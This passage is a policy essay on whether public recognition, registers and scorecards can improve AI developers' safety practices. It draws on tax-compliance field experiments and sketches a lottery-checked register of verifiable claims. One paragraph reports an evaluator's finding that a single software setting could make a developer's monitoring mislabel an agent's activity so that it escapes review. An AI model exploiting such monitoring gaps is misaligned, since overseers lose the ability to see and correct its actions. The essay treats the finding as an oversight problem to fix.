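Recognition worked best in the field when someone independent had seen the conduct itself, as the nurses in Sierra Leone's vaccination clinics had. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar case in AI. After independent auditors published gaps in some AI systems' accuracy for different groups, the providers narrowed them. Outsiders can measure such errors by testing the product.

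Outsiders cannot see much of what matters for safety at an AI developer. At Anthropic, the METR evaluator found that changing one software setting could make the company's monitoring mislabel an agent's activity, which would then probably escape review. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic had not known about it, and a reader of its published reports could not have found it.

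Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely shows how a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, depend heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

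Rewarding the visible part of compliance can also make it less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings to investors were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure to risk. Safety reports could similarly lose their value as evidence if every developer published one to earn a badge.

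### Whom developers compare themselves with

Households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more, and landlords in Kampala paid less tax after seeing how few others paid. A tax office can limit this harm by writing only to late payers. Nobody can target AI developers this way, because they all read the same scorecards and the leaders can see exactly how far ahead they are.

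Developers with competitor clauses in their safety frameworks could also use a low industry average as grounds for relaxing safeguards. The large developers' scores already cluster in the middle of the transparency index, so comparison with the average would not lead most of them to improve much. A fixed standard avoids both problems because a developer that meets it does not learn how little the others do.

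### Whether recognition is worth the cost

The field experiments mostly involved small requests, such as voting or paying for Dhaka's cheapest VAT package. Among American tax debtors, only those with small debts responded to peer pressure.

Hosting a few evaluators is a modest cost for a large developer, and it may save money by catching faults early. The greater risk is that they find something damaging. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes too. Charnock and colleagues point out that, as long as assessments are voluntary, developers that volunteer take on legal and reputational risks that the others avoid.

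Slowing development costs much more than hosting evaluators. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 16.8 billion dollars, so a delay that lost the company 1 per cent of that would cost 168 million dollars. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This is what one would expect if a good reputation is enough to motivate cheap steps but not expensive ones.

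A tax office that raises the share of firms paying from 30 to 34 per cent has done well, because an extra payment helps no matter which firm makes it. With AI, one developer that skips its tests could cause harm that good conduct by the other twelve can't offset. Navaie similarly argues that safety research must limit the worst outcome rather than improve the average. Recognition is least likely to influence the worst performer, which may have stopped answering surveys or never cared about its grade.

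### A scheme that recognises only checkable facts

The scheme below is an illustration that no one has proposed as a whole. Developers would earn recognition only for facts that a checker can verify, because outsiders cannot see most of what matters.

| Claim | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published a safety report before releasing the model | Compare the dated file with the release date | Whether the report is any good |
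| The report names an outside tester | Ask the tester when it worked, what access it had and who paid | Whether the developer acted on the findings |
| The developer filed reportable incidents on time | Compare its filings with a random sample of internal logs | Incidents that nobody logged |

It would work as follows:

1. For each new model, the developer submits the three claims to an independent body, with a digital fingerprint of its safety report so that nobody can alter the report unnoticed.
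2. The body lists the model on a public register if all three claims appear to be true.
3. Every quarter, it draws a quarter of the new claims by lottery and checks them.
4. If a claim looks false, the developer has two weeks to correct any mistake by the checker.
5. If the claim is false, the body removes the listing and publishes the reason.

The lottery and the digital fingerprint come from Navaie's proposals for safety research. He argues that a lottery stops a laboratory from playing down its strongest claims to avoid checks on them, and that selection should not depend on whether a claim is controversial. For the incident logs, the body would need evaluators inside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest unannounced visits within an agreed period, which give a developer less chance to tidy up. They warn, however, that vetting and security make such visits hard to arrange.

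If 13 developers each released four models a year, they would make 156 claims, and the body would check 39. Each false claim would have a 25 per cent chance of being checked, and a developer that made six false claims would have an 82 per cent chance of facing at least one check. Suppose that a listing is worth 10 million dollars to a developer and that losing it publicly would cost a further 30 million. If a check always exposes a false claim, the earlier model of false reports implies that a developer does better to make a claim true than to lie when doing so costs up to 10 million. If the body checked only 5 per cent of claims, that limit would fall to 2 million. The incident claim would be the least reliable, because a checker who samples logs will miss some of what a developer has hidden.

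All 13 developers could qualify, or none. The register could also show which of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels the outside testing reached, so that testing only the public product would not earn the same entry as testing with access to internal records. Developers would get credit for reporting incidents on time, regardless of the number, so they would have no reason to stop looking for them.

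The body could list developers in the register even if they refuse to take part, since anyone can see whether they published a report and named a tester. This would remove some of the advantage of staying out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes another inducement, which is to give shared safety information only to developers that share their own. A developer would value a warning about a newly discovered danger even if no customer had ever heard of the register.

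The scheme has a large gap because it judges a report's timing against public release. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, and a report published the day before release may come after months of use inside the company. The register could count the start of wide internal use as the release, but only someone with inside access could confirm the date.

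### Why thirteen companies are too few for a simple experiment

With only 13 developers, a randomised experiment would probably miss even a large effect of recognition. Suppose seven developers, chosen at random, were offered recognition and the other six were not. If half of all developers would publish their reports on time anyway, and recognition raised this to 80 per cent, the experiment would have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even if all seven recognised developers published on time, the result would be significant only if no more than two of the other six did. Researchers would need about 2,900 firms in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as Dhaka's 3.4 points.

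The developers left out would also see what their rivals had gained, and might change their own conduct in response.

Randomising indicators instead of companies, as suggested earlier, would give researchers far more to compare. If a scorecard team publicised a different random half of its 100 indicators for each company, it would have 650 publicised marks and 650 private ones. If each mark moved independently and companies would otherwise earn about 40 per cent of the points, the team could reliably detect a rise of about 8 percentage points. But the marks aren't independent, because a company that starts reporting on its data usually earns several points at once. In the worst case, with ten topics per company and all the marks on a topic moving together, the team would have to randomise whole topics and could reliably detect only a rise of about 24 percentage points or more.

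Companies might also move effort from the private indicators to the publicised ones, which would make recognition look more effective than it was. Comparing marks on the private indicators with the previous year's would show whether they had fallen.

The team could also release one company's results each month, in random order, and compare companies whose results were out with those still waiting. A new law would affect both groups, so the team would be less likely to mistake its effect for that of the scorecard. But companies that knew their turn was coming might improve early, which would hide part of the scorecard's effect.

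The audiences are easier to study than the developers because they include many more people. Researchers could show several thousand job applicants or corporate buyers descriptions of AI companies with randomly assigned safety records, then ask them to choose a company. People may claim to care more about safety than they do, so real job applications and contracts would be better evidence. Still, if safety records did not affect even stated choices, there would be little reason to expect recognition to work through those audiences.

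### Would recognition delay binding audits?

A developer with a clean entry on a public register could tell legislators that the problem is already being dealt with. Legislators in California and New York have already dropped compulsory outside checks from their bills, and a voluntary scheme would give opponents of such checks another argument. Delaying compulsory checks in this way would be harmful because a clean entry is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

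Supporters can reply that recognition encourages companies to keep the records that audits need. If a company has no dated reports, list of outside testers or incident log, an auditor has to reconstruct them. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that evidence from embedded assessments can help a developer meet California's requirement to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer and its assessors would also have settled contracts, security rules and access before a legal deadline.

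This reply is right about the records but doesn't answer the worry about politics. It is also weaker for AI than for small shops. Dhaka's tax office could never audit every shop, so it needed something that worked without audits. A regulator could visit 13 developers every year if it had the legal power and enough skilled staff, but a popular register might make legislators less willing to provide either. Giving the scheme an expiry date would be one safeguard. In Illinois, for example, it could end in 2028, when independent audits become compulsory, and its files could go to the auditors.
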